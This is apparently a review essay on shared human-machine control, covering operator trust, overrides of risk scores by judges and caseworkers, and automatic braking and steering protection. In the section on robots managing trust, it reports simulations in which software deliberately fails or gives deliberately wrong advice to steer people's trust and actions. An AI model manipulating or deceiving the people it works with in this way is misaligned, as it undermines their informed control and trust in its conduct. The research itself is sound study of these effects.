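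Operators' trust in the machine also reflects their own performance. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 people guided a robot arm in the next room along a wavy line while tapping a rhythm on a keyboard. The software blended their commands with its own, with the machine's share set at either 0.2 or 0.8. The average tracking error was 2.2 centimetres at the lower share and 0.8 centimetres at the higher. Trust fell as the error rose, with a correlation of −0.56, so the error accounted for about a third of the variation in trust.

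The robot's own controller was highly accurate at both settings. When the robot's share of the command was 0.2, the operator supplied the other four fifths, so most of the wobble was the operator's. People seem to have given the robot lower ratings for a joint result that they had largely caused. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the correlation mixes rounds with high and low machine shares, and people may have liked getting more help. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect comfort with a better result rather than greater trust.

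But if people do judge the robot by the joint result, a trust-based rule could reinforce whatever trust an operator starts with. A wary operator gets a small machine share, steers badly, trusts the robot less, and then gets an even smaller share. A confident operator gets a large share and a good result, and becomes more confident. The same robot might end up steering for one and idle for the other because their initial trust differed. Pan and colleagues kept the share fixed during each round, so this loop could not have occurred in their experiment.

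Other influences on trust have even less to do with the machine. Pearson and colleagues (2016) had 126 people choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Trust in the tool fell as the participants' workload rose. A rule that allocates control according to trust might therefore give the most work to operators who are already the busiest.

Some influences on trust are hard to classify as mistakes. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes two experiments, with 54 people in total, in which a robot advised each participant whether to take protection into buildings that might contain gunmen. Using protection took extra time, and going without it risked injury. When the software began with no information about how people weigh time against injury, adopting each participant's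 own weighting increased their trust and made them think the team was doing better, although its objective performance didn't improve. But a participant who cares more about safety than speed has good reason to trust a robot with the same priorities, even if it is no better at the task.

### When the robot manages trust

A robot could try to change the operator's trust instead of following it, and Chen and colleagues built one that does. It clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick the object up first. The team gets 1 point when the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It gets nothing when the person picks up the object, and loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. A person trying to maximise the score should therefore let the robot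 take the glass only if it succeeds more than three times in four.

The software can't observe trust directly, so it assigns a probability to each of seven levels of trust and revises those probabilities after every success, failure or intervention. It then chooses the next object based on the expected points over the whole task, taking into account how each move would affect the person's trust. Engineers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process.

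Chen and colleagues tested trust-aware software with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory, using a robot that always succeeded. The software started with the bottles and left the glass until last. A comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass. With the trust-aware robot, people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory, and their teams scored more. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the benefit seems to have come from leaving the risky object until trust had had time to grow.

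The result that supports the objection came from a simulation. The researchers gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points, and let the robot fail on purpose. Over 10,000 simulated runs, a policy that maximised the team's score averaged −1.36 points, and one that maximised trust averaged −1.65.

Under the better policy, the robot reached for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If the person did nothing, the robot inferred high trust and deliberately fumbled the bottles. By the time it reached for the glass, the person was wary enough to take over. The people were simulated using a model fitted to the online participants, although *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) cites the finding as the result of a human-subject study.

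Both policies scored badly. Although the software had the correct failure rate for the glass, the arm couldn't speak, so it could influence the person only by succeeding or failing. The team could have scored 2.9 points if the robot had left the glass to the person and cleared everything else. Dividing the work by competence in this way would have been much better than even the best management of trust.

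A designer also can't treat the operator's trust as an independent opinion of the machine once the software chooses its actions partly for their effect on trust. Guo and colleagues simulated a robot advising a person who does the opposite of its advice when they distrust it. The software learned to give deliberately wrong advice so that the person would do the right thing. Guo and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for gaining trust, which was largest early in the task, so the software then chose its advice partly to raise trust.

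### Can operators learn when to trust?

Defenders can reply that mistaken trust is a training problem, just as new drivers who misjudge braking distances need more practice rather than a ban on braking. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes how this might work for search-and-rescue teams. Before a mission, the team learns how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as eye movements, and the system then tries to raise or dampen trust, or reduces the robot's autonomy.

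Their plan is a framework that still needs testing, and they acknowledge the obstacles. People interpret questions about trust differently and have different ideas of what a robot is. Teams that form in an emergency may have no time for surveys or training, so they have to start with what researchers call swift trust, which draws on things like stereotypes, certificates and appearances.

Experiments show that information can change trust, but the reply also needs it to make trust more accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why their aid might err increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. Webb and Hunt cite a study in which telling people about a chatbot beforehand changed how trustworthy and capable they thought it was. In the robot example, an explanation that raised trust from 0.3 to 0.8 on all kinds of ground would increase failures from 4.0% to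 4.2%. Useful training would have to teach operators something specific, such as that the software handles clutter badly, and they would have to remember it while driving.

Prompts during the task look more promising. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes, and the reliability of its automatic inspection varied with the weather. If someone kept relying on the drone when they would have done better by hand, the software showed a simple cue. The cues reduced overtrust in the right way, by making people's reliance depend more on the situation.

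It also creates a difficulty for the defender, because software can give such a cue only if it has an estimate of when the person would do better than the machine. A designer could use that estimate to allocate control directly, and trust would improve performance only if it contained information that the estimate lacked. There may be other reasons to persuade operators instead of overruling them, but they come from acceptance, accountability and endorsement.

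Claims that a method improves calibration should also be read with care, because many studies don't check trust against the machine's performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asks users whether they think their trust matches the system's abilities, and acknowledges that a direct test would need independent evidence of those abilities. *Trust in automated vehicles* finds that driving researchers, too, more often assess calibration without an objective measure than with one, and defends the practice as a better way to understand how people use automation. It may be, but drivers who trust a car too much will usually say their trust is about right.

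### The machine's estimate can be wrong too

A better reply is that the objection compares operators' actual trust with an ideal allocation of control, which no designer can achieve because nobody can tell for certain whether the human or the machine will do better on the next stretch. Designers have to choose between imperfect signals, and software's estimate of its own competence can also be badly wrong. If a camera lens is smeared, for example, the software may mistake clutter for open ground and report high confidence.

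The formula for trust also applies to any other signal. If a map distinguishes open from cluttered ground correctly 90% of the time, allocating control by the map gives a failure rate of 2.8%, compared with 3.5% for trust that is right 70% of the time. If somebody has moved half the pallets since the last survey and the map is right only 60% of the time, the rate is 3.8%, and trust is the better signal. The strength of the objection therefore depends on what other information the designer has about the situation, and on whether some of an operator's doubts are about things the machine has missed.

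The machine also needs an estimate of how likely the operator is to fail. The software might correctly predict a 12% chance that the robot will fail in clutter, but that is a reason to hand over control only if the operator's chance of failure is lower, and at the end of a long shift it might be 15%. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by assuming that the robot's failure rate was known and that a person who stepped in would always clear the object. The blending experiment by Du and colleagues is better evidence that an estimate of the robot's competence can work as a signal, though it was done in a laboratory.

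Engineers can test the machine's estimate on thousands of recorded stretches before anyone relies on it, whereas they would have to check trust for each operator, and check it again as that operator gained experience. This favours the machine's estimate when the recordings resemble the job, but the tests are a less reliable guide to its performance when the job keeps changing.

### Which arguments the objection touches

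The argument from acceptance still largely holds, because operators are just as likely to switch off a machine they distrust by mistake as one they distrust for good reason. The objection does reduce the expected gain, since a trust-based rule may withdraw the software's help when the operator would have tolerated it. It also rules out treating high trust as a reason to give the machine more control, though the argument from acceptance gave little support for that anyway.

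The objection weakens the argument from accountability more than the argument from acceptance. People can have a right to decide even when they decide badly. But in the ordering of Flemisch and colleagues, authority can't exceed ability, and miscalibrated trust is evidence that an operator lacks the ability to judge who should be in control. The operator's mistakes may also hurt people who never agreed to the operator's authority, such as the pedestrian. Operators can still claim a say in who has control, but following their trust from moment to moment becomes a poor way to give them one.

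The objection barely affects endorsement, which does not depend on a feeling of trust. Evidence that trust is often mistaken may even change what a sensible operator endorses. Someone who has learned that their trust drops after one visible error, or rises when they are tired, could reasonably agree in advance to a rule that ignores their trust.

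## Whether an operator's doubts carry information the machine lacks

An operator's doubts are worth following if they arise mainly where the machine has made a mistake it can't detect. Letting the operator refuse the machine's help then improves the work. If refusals are unrelated to the machine's errors, respecting them won't improve results, and the only reason to do so is fairness to the person who answers for the outcome.

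Much of the evidence comes from offices and courtrooms, where software recommends a decision and a person accepts or overrides it. These people don't share control of a vehicle with a machine, but researchers can see from the records which recommendations they refused and can check some of those refusals against later outcomes.

### Comparing overrides with acceptances

The basic test is to compare the machine's error rate in the cases operators override with its error rate in the cases they accept. If the two rates are the same, the overrides carry no information about the machine's errors.

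In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of people who used software to spot undersea threats, participants rejected about 20% of the software's valid cues and about 75% of its invalid ones. At those rates, if the software gave 1,000 cues and 100 of them were invalid, participants would reject about 180 valid cues and 75 invalid ones.

| | Invalid cues | Valid cues | Software's error rate |
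|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 75 | 180 | 29% |
| Accepted | 25 | 720 | 3% |

These doubts are very informative, because the software is wrong almost nine times as often when people override it as when they accept its cues. But they can still be a bad reason to overrule the machine. A team that ignored every rejected cue would make 205 mistakes, 180 by ignoring valid cues and 25 by accepting invalid ones, while a team that accepted every cue would make only 100.

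More generally, let e be the machine's error rate, h the share of its errors that operators override, and f the share of its correct recommendations that they override. If every recommendation is a yes or a no, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding reduces errors only when

e × h > (1 − e) × f

In the example, overrides help only if more than about 21% of the cues are invalid. The better the machine gets, the more selective operators have to be for their overrides to help. Below that threshold, a doubt can still be useful if it leads to a recheck instead of an override. A reliable recheck of the 255 rejected cues would leave only 25 mistakes.

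The participants' trust in the software fell from session to session, but their rates of accepting and rejecting cues stayed fairly steady. The researchers link the fall in trust to fatigue, so a designer who relied on the trust ratings would have reduced the software's role because people were tired.

### Child-welfare staff and the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusually good chance to study how people override a machine's advice. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from administrative records. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home reached 18, the software flagged the call, and staff could skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval. But the software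 sometimes used wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of a family's history, so some displayed scores were too high or too low.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the software should have produced. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those the software should not have flagged. Overall, their decisions followed the correct scores, which they never saw, more closely than the displayed ones.

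Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They clearly corrected the high ones only near the top of the scale. A fuller statistical analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) also found that staff were slightly inclined to defer to the software when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Even so, they overrode the software appropriately in most cases.

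A "correct" score here is only what the software would have displayed without the fault, so a decision that agreed with it could still be wrong. The results of investigations give some evidence about whether the decisions were right. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. But other people in the same agency made those later decisions, and there is no such check on the calls that staff chose not to investigate.

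Staff were well placed to notice the errors because they heard the calls, could look up the correct family history themselves, and had learned to judge calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after the software arrives will do as well. The case shows that people with more accurate versions of the software's data can catch its mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that they could outperform the software when it was working properly.

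An override also isn't always a sign of distrust. Hotline staff may trust the score as an estimate of risk and still decide against an investigation because someone visited the family last month. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. That habit may be sensible, but it applies to mid-range scores in general and doesn't reflect a doubt about any particular family.

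### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The hotline staff had real errors to find, whereas the MUFASA project tested how air traffic controllers treat advice they had once thought good enough to use. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the method. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland first steered simulated aircraft away from collisions by hand. The researchers then disguised the traffic patterns by rotating them and renaming the entry and exit points, and showed the controllers solutions that supposedly came from automation. Half were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable ones.

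According to TU Delft, controllers accepted their own solutions more often and faster than a colleague's, but still rejected 23.8% of their own. Machine error is unlikely to explain these rejections, because the same solutions had worked for the same controllers before. In the formula, f would be about 0.24. Even if controllers also caught every bad solution, their overrides would reduce errors only if the machine was wrong more than 19% of the time.

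The formula overstates the harm of needless refusals in air traffic control, though, because most conflicts between aircraft have several safe solutions. A controller who rejects one will usually choose another that works, so a needless refusal is more likely to waste time than to cause an accident.

The controllers may have been prejudiced against automation, or they may have solved the same problem differently on different days. Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for evidence of both in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20 solutions, which left too few refusals to reveal a prejudice, though they rated the "human" advice as slightly safer. Giving nine trainees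 a clearer display of the traffic made no difference to how often they accepted advice.

The controllers' inconsistency is a more plausible explanation. Each of the 14 had solved the same conflict four times by hand. The researchers classified the solutions in four ways, and by at least one of these, ten controllers chose the same kind of solution every time and the other four did so three times. But Westin found that they were consistent only in broad strategy, such as which aircraft should pass behind the other, and varied in details such as the exact heading. A controller might therefore reject their own solution because today they would turn the aircraft ten degrees less. That refusal would be evidence of the controller's preference, not of the machine's competence.

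Acceptance was also hard to interpret. Two participants said they had accepted solutions they disagreed with, so a system that monitored only refusals would have missed their doubts.

### Judges who override risk scores

The best evidence on how overrides affect results comes from American bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a city where software scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, then recommends release or detention. The judge may override the recommendation.

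Overrides are difficult to judge here because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether detention was necessary. The researchers got around this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, and the behaviour of those defendants helps to fill in the missing results. For each judge, the researchers then estimated

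effect of overrides = M_judge − M_software

M_judge is the share of released defendants who later missed court or were arrested again. M_software is what that share would have been if the software had released the same number of people, starting with those at lowest risk. The number has to be the same because otherwise a judge would look like a bad predictor just for preferring to release more people.

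On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The software did better than 90% of the judges and worse than the other 10%. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. Another 20% or so made overrides that were better than chance but worse than the software's recommendations, so their doubts carried some information, but too little to justify overruling the software.

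The better and worse judges overrode the software about equally often, and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information that the software lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors in the case. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case where a different defendant had committed a violent crime while on release. In a survey, the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The two groups didn't differ in years of experience.

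*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cautions that the sample had only 62 judges and treats the explanation for why some did better as suggestive. Research on other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires, and another in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

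Pressure also affects whether judges follow the software. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, possibly because following a recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if the defendant commits another crime. Accountability can therefore change how often people reject the machine's advice without giving them better reasons for rejecting it.

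*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that a clinician who rejects a recommendation is giving an expert's opinion about a particular patient, and that developers can use such opinions to improve the software. The results for judges suggest checking the opinions first, since software that learned from every judge's overrides would learn mostly from judges who did worse than the software did. In medicine, developers could check the opinions against patients' outcomes, which the paper points out are observable.

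### When people and AI do better together

Experiments on people working with AI suggest that doubts are more useful when the person is good at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

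A human had the final say in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In the bird task, people corrected 17 more of the AI's answers per 100 than they spoiled, while in the review task they spoiled 4 more than they corrected. The AI's error rate can't explain this difference because it was the same in both tasks.

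Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found the same overall pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

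Combinations of people and AI did relatively well when each handled different parts of the task. That analysis was exploratory, but it gives some support to dividing work according to who is better at each part.

### Does trust predict how well people take over?

Operators' trust could help a designer even if it revealed nothing about the machine's errors, provided it predicted how well operators would take over when the machine failed. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2022), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, tested this with a simulated air traffic control task in which automation sometimes missed a conflict between aircraft. When participants' trust rose above their own average, they were slower to deal with the next missed conflict, but only if their trust was average or high compared with the rest of the group. This counts against giving the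 machine control when trust rises, because it would gain control just as its human backup became slower.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) got a different result with 204 students. The automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts between aircraft correctly and missed the other six. For half the students it resolved conflicts by itself, and for the other half it only highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. Every three minutes, the students rated their trust, workload, fatigue and engagement. When their trust was above their own average, they resolved more of the conflicts that the automation missed.

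The two findings are compatible, since the first is about speed and the second about accuracy, but they have opposite implications for a trust-based rule. According to the first, an operator whose trust has fallen is well placed to take control, but according to the second, that operator is more likely to miss something. Results for the other ratings also differed between the studies. Higher workload was associated with worse accuracy in the second study but had no effect in the first. A rise in fatigue was associated with worse accuracy in the second study, but with faster responses among the less tired participants in the first. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and call for more research.

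The kind of automation mattered too. Students who had been judging highlighted aircraft dealt with missed conflicts faster than those whose automation had resolved conflicts for them. An earlier meta-analysis similarly found that people are worse at taking over from automation that does more of the work. For a designer who wants a capable human backup, keeping the operator involved may therefore be more effective than tracking trust.

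### When doubts are worth following

Operators' doubts are most useful when they draw on information that the machine lacks. The hotline staff could see the correct family history, and the better judges learned something from defendants' circumstances. Retail studies reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues fit this pattern. Overriding automated decisions about prices and stock often hurts results, but store managers can help by considering things the software ignores, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop. But having extra information isn't enough, since the worse judges also had it and it made their decisions less accurate.

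Operators also need to be good at the task without the machine, which is different from having long experience of it. The judges' years of experience made no difference, but people who could identify birds well on their own improved on the AI. Operators who have always worked with the machine may never develop an independent judgement to compare with its output.

Feedback ought to help as well, but there is less direct evidence for it. Bail judges never find out how the people they detained would have behaved, which may be one reason experience didn't improve their overrides. But in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, people saw the right answer after every picture and their trust still didn't follow the aid's reliability. Feedback may be useful only if operators can also work out what made the machine fail.

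By these standards, a robot's remote operator is better placed than a judge because the operator soon finds out whether a decision was right, such as whether the robot hit the pallet. But an operator who watches through the robot's own camera is worse placed than a judge to add information that the software lacks, unless, for example, someone in the warehouse phones to say that a delivery has blocked the aisle.

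Even a well-informed doubt is usually about something specific, such as the blocked aisle or one family's history. A trust estimate reduces that doubt to an overall level of trust, which then carries over to the next task. If the operator's trust falls because of the blocked aisle, a trust-based rule also reduces the robot's share of control in the open yard, where the software drives better. The evidence that operators can catch a machine's mistakes is therefore a much stronger reason to let them refuse its help in a particular case than to adjust control to their overall trust.

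## When the machine may take control without the operator's consent

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine should sometimes be able to take control without the operator's consent, at least for a while. They call this machine-initiated trading of authority. People can miss a hazard, misread it, or understand it but respond too late. A driver with half a second to act, for example, has too little time to accept or refuse the machine's help. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore think that the common engineering principle that the human must have final authority over automation is right only in some contexts.

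They start from two ways a driver's behaviour can be wrong for the traffic. A driver may fail to do something the situation requires, such as braking when the car in front slows sharply, or may do something it rules out, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind. In either case, the software can warn the driver or act by itself. The choice depends on the road and on what the driver is doing, not on the driver's trust.

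### Braking for a driver who hasn't braked

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind is looking at a phone. Inagaki and Sheridan compare a warning with automatic braking by calculating how likely each is to prevent the accident:

Warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Quotation marks distinguish what the software concludes from what is true.

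- P("U"|U) is the probability that the software classifies the traffic as unsafe when it really is unsafe.
- P("NA"|NA) is the probability that the software detects that the driver is taking no action when the driver really is taking none.
- P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates an action in response to the warning.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the software's two judgements fail independently. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.70, the probability of preventing the accident is about 0.65 with a warning and about 0.93 with automatic braking. In 100 such emergencies, braking would prevent about 28 more accidents.

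In this model, the warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking, whatever the values, because it has the same two factors multiplied by a third that can't be more than 1. It is harder to say what happens when the software is wrong.

When the traffic is safe (S), the software will intervene needlessly with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). This probability is the same whether the software warns the driver or brakes, but a needless warning annoys drivers and leads them to ignore the next one, while a needless emergency stop may get the car hit from behind.

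Inagaki and Sheridan describe these costs without calculating them, but it is easy to add them to the model. Let n_U be the number of emergencies in which the driver isn't braking, n_S the number of safe moments the software checks, and c the chance that a needless stop causes a crash. If all crashes are equally bad and needless warnings cause none, automatic braking leads to fewer crashes than a warning when

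n_U × P("U"|U) × (1 − P(IA|warning)) > n_S × P("U"|S) × c

Suppose there are 100 emergencies and a million safe moments, and the software mistakes one safe moment in 10,000 for an unsafe one. Automatic braking is better as long as fewer than about 28% of needless stops cause a crash. If the error rate is one in 1,000, the limit falls to about 3%. The base rate of emergencies therefore matters for automatic braking, as it does for alarms.

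Software can reduce its false alarms by waiting for more information, but this leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. Automatic brakes and the F-16's collision avoidance system can wait longer because they don't have to leave time for a human to react.

The software may also brake when the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, since a car's electronics can easily detect a foot on the brake. If it does happen, they expect the driver to notice only a slightly stronger stop.

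### Stopping a driver who wants to change lanes

Preventing a lane change is harder, because the software has to predict what the driver is about to do from clues such as more frequent glances at the side mirror. If it predicts a lane change, it checks the next lane for a faster car approaching. If it detects one, it can sound a warning. It can also make the steering wheel stiffer, so that the driver has to push harder to change lanes, which Inagaki and Sheridan call *soft protection*. Or it can briefly ignore the driver's steering, which they call *hard protection*.

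Hard protection prevents the accident whenever the software is right about both the driver's intention and the traffic. A warning or soft protection works only if the driver also gives up the lane change. If the software detects the intention 90% of the time and the approaching car 95% of the time, hard protection would prevent about 86% of the accidents. If drivers give up 70% of the time after a warning and 80% of the time when soft protection stiffens the wheel, a warning would prevent about 60% and soft protection about 68%.

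When the software wrongly classifies a safe lane change as unsafe, the ranking reverses. A warning is a nuisance, and a stiffer wheel takes some extra effort to turn, but hard protection prevents a manoeuvre that the driver may need. Such mistakes are difficult to eliminate because engineers tend to prefer a false alarm to a missed hazard, and because no single threshold suits every driver. A gap that looks comfortable to one driver may frighten another.

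In the Japanese teaching note *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, Inagaki (2018) says that hard protection works if someone can guarantee that the machine's judgement is never wrong. He imagines a lorry full of petrol braking suddenly ahead while a car approaches in the next lane. If braking can't prevent a collision with the lorry, swerving in front of the other car may be the better option. Software that checked only the next lane would correctly detect the approaching car but still steer the driver into the lorry. The model doesn't account for this kind of mistake, because it classes a manoeuvre as safe or unsafe regardless of what will happen if the driver doesn't make it.

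Drivers can also misjudge soft protection. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, found that it could be less effective when drivers reasoned incorrectly under uncertainty. A driver who sees no car in the mirror may think the stiff wheel is faulty and turn it anyway.

### What drivers accepted in the simulator

Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers in simulator experiments readily accepted automatic braking. The drivers did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they could not do or failed to do, but resist a machine that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest addressing this by letting the driver take back control, as soft protection does.

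An early experiment from the same research programme, Inagaki and Itoh's *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (2006), makes this harder to interpret. Ten students drove round a simulated motorway while answering a spoken sum every three seconds, which took some of their attention off the road. In one scenario, roadworks closed their lane while a faster car was in their blind spot. In another, a car cut in front of them and braked. Each driver met each hazard twice with no help, twice with a warning, and twice with automatic intervention.

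| | Crashes when changing lanes | Crashes when a car cut in |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Warning | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Automatic intervention | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Drivers found automatic braking as acceptable as the warning, but found hard protection against lane changes less acceptable. These ratings fit the conjecture. However, hard protection did no better than the warning in this experiment, and the difference between one crash and three is too small to rank them. The students may therefore have been sensible to prefer the warning, which left them in control.

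Later results are more favourable to hard protection. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) found that hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection and was as acceptable to drivers as soft protection or a warning. *Design and evaluation of steering protection for avoiding collisions* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2014) reports that hard protection was also more effective than a warning, and that soft protection was about as effective as a warning. A stiffer wheel may therefore add less than the invented figures above suggest. But *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (Muslim and Itoh, 2018) says that drivers in the 2014 work accepted soft protection more. The evidence that drivers resent being stopped is therefore mixed.

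Drivers in the early experiment may also have disliked hard protection because they couldn't see the reason for it. When a car cut in, the driver could see why the brakes came on, but a car in the blind spot was hidden, and the driver may have felt only a steering wheel that had stopped working. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) found that drivers accepted interventions started by the machine as long as these couldn't surprise them. *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006), from the same programme, likewise reports that drivers didn't always appreciate an intervention when they failed to understand its purpose.

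The two explanations suggest different designs. If drivers dislike being stopped, the designer should let them override the block. The designer can keep hard protection if drivers only dislike being surprised, and tell them about the hidden car at the moment the wheel locks. An experiment could distinguish the explanations by blocking lane changes both when the other car is visible and when it is hidden.

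Ten students aged 21 to 24 also can't represent drivers in general. In *Effects of Demographic Characteristics on Driver Reaction and Acceptance*, Muslim, Antona-Makoshi and colleagues (2022) tested automated cars that responded in different ways to a traffic jam ahead. They found that acceptance varied with drivers' gender, age and experience.

### Letting a robot plan the work

Sometimes people prefer to let a machine decide even when there is no emergency. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 24 people each led a small team that fetched kits of parts and assembled a Lego model. The other members were a robot that could only fetch and a human assistant who could fetch and build. In one round, the participant allocated all the work. In another, the participant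 chose their own tasks and the robot allocated the rest. In a third, the robot allocated everything. The robot decided the order of the tasks in every round.

Participants in Gombolay and colleagues' study were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated all the work, although the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing the allocation. Planning took an average of 315 seconds when participants did it all and 30 seconds when the robot did, while assembly time fell from 582 seconds to 520. More than four fifths of the time saved therefore came from planning. When participants had a say, they gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot gave them.

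This shows that people don't always want as much authority as they can get. But it fits the conjecture about lane changes, because the robot relieved participants of a chore and didn't stop them from doing something they wanted. One participant who disagreed wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

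The experiment is weaker evidence about real workplaces. Each round lasted about 15 minutes, nobody's job depended on the result, and participants had no chance to get faster at planning with practice. They also judged an arrangement they had tried and could compare with the alternatives, which is closer to giving consent than to having a machine take control without it. The experiment therefore supports letting workers hand over decisions more than it supports taking decisions from them.

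### Automatic braking on real roads

Automatic emergency braking is now common enough for researchers to measure its effect on public roads. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without it. Cars with only a collision warning ran into the car ahead 27% less often than similar cars without one, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. Later systems seem to be slightly better. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the US government estimated that automatic braking reduced such crashes by 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

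These were comparisons of cars that people had bought, so the drivers may have differed as well as the brakes. Still, the order matches the model's prediction, and the figures include any change in drivers' behaviour caused by having the system. This matters because regulators used to worry that drivers would stop paying attention. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, says that this worry led to Japanese systems that braked late, to make collisions less damaging rather than to prevent them.

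Inagaki thought the worry that emergency braking would make drivers less attentive was exaggerated. A driver who relies on cruise control can relax for an hour, he argued, but emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, too short a time to make use of the attention it frees. He also doubted that drivers would risk their lives on a system they had hardly ever seen working. The first argument is weak, because a driver who believes the brakes will come on if necessary can read messages throughout a journey. The crash figures are a better answer, because they show that any loss of attention hasn't been large enough to cancel the benefit.

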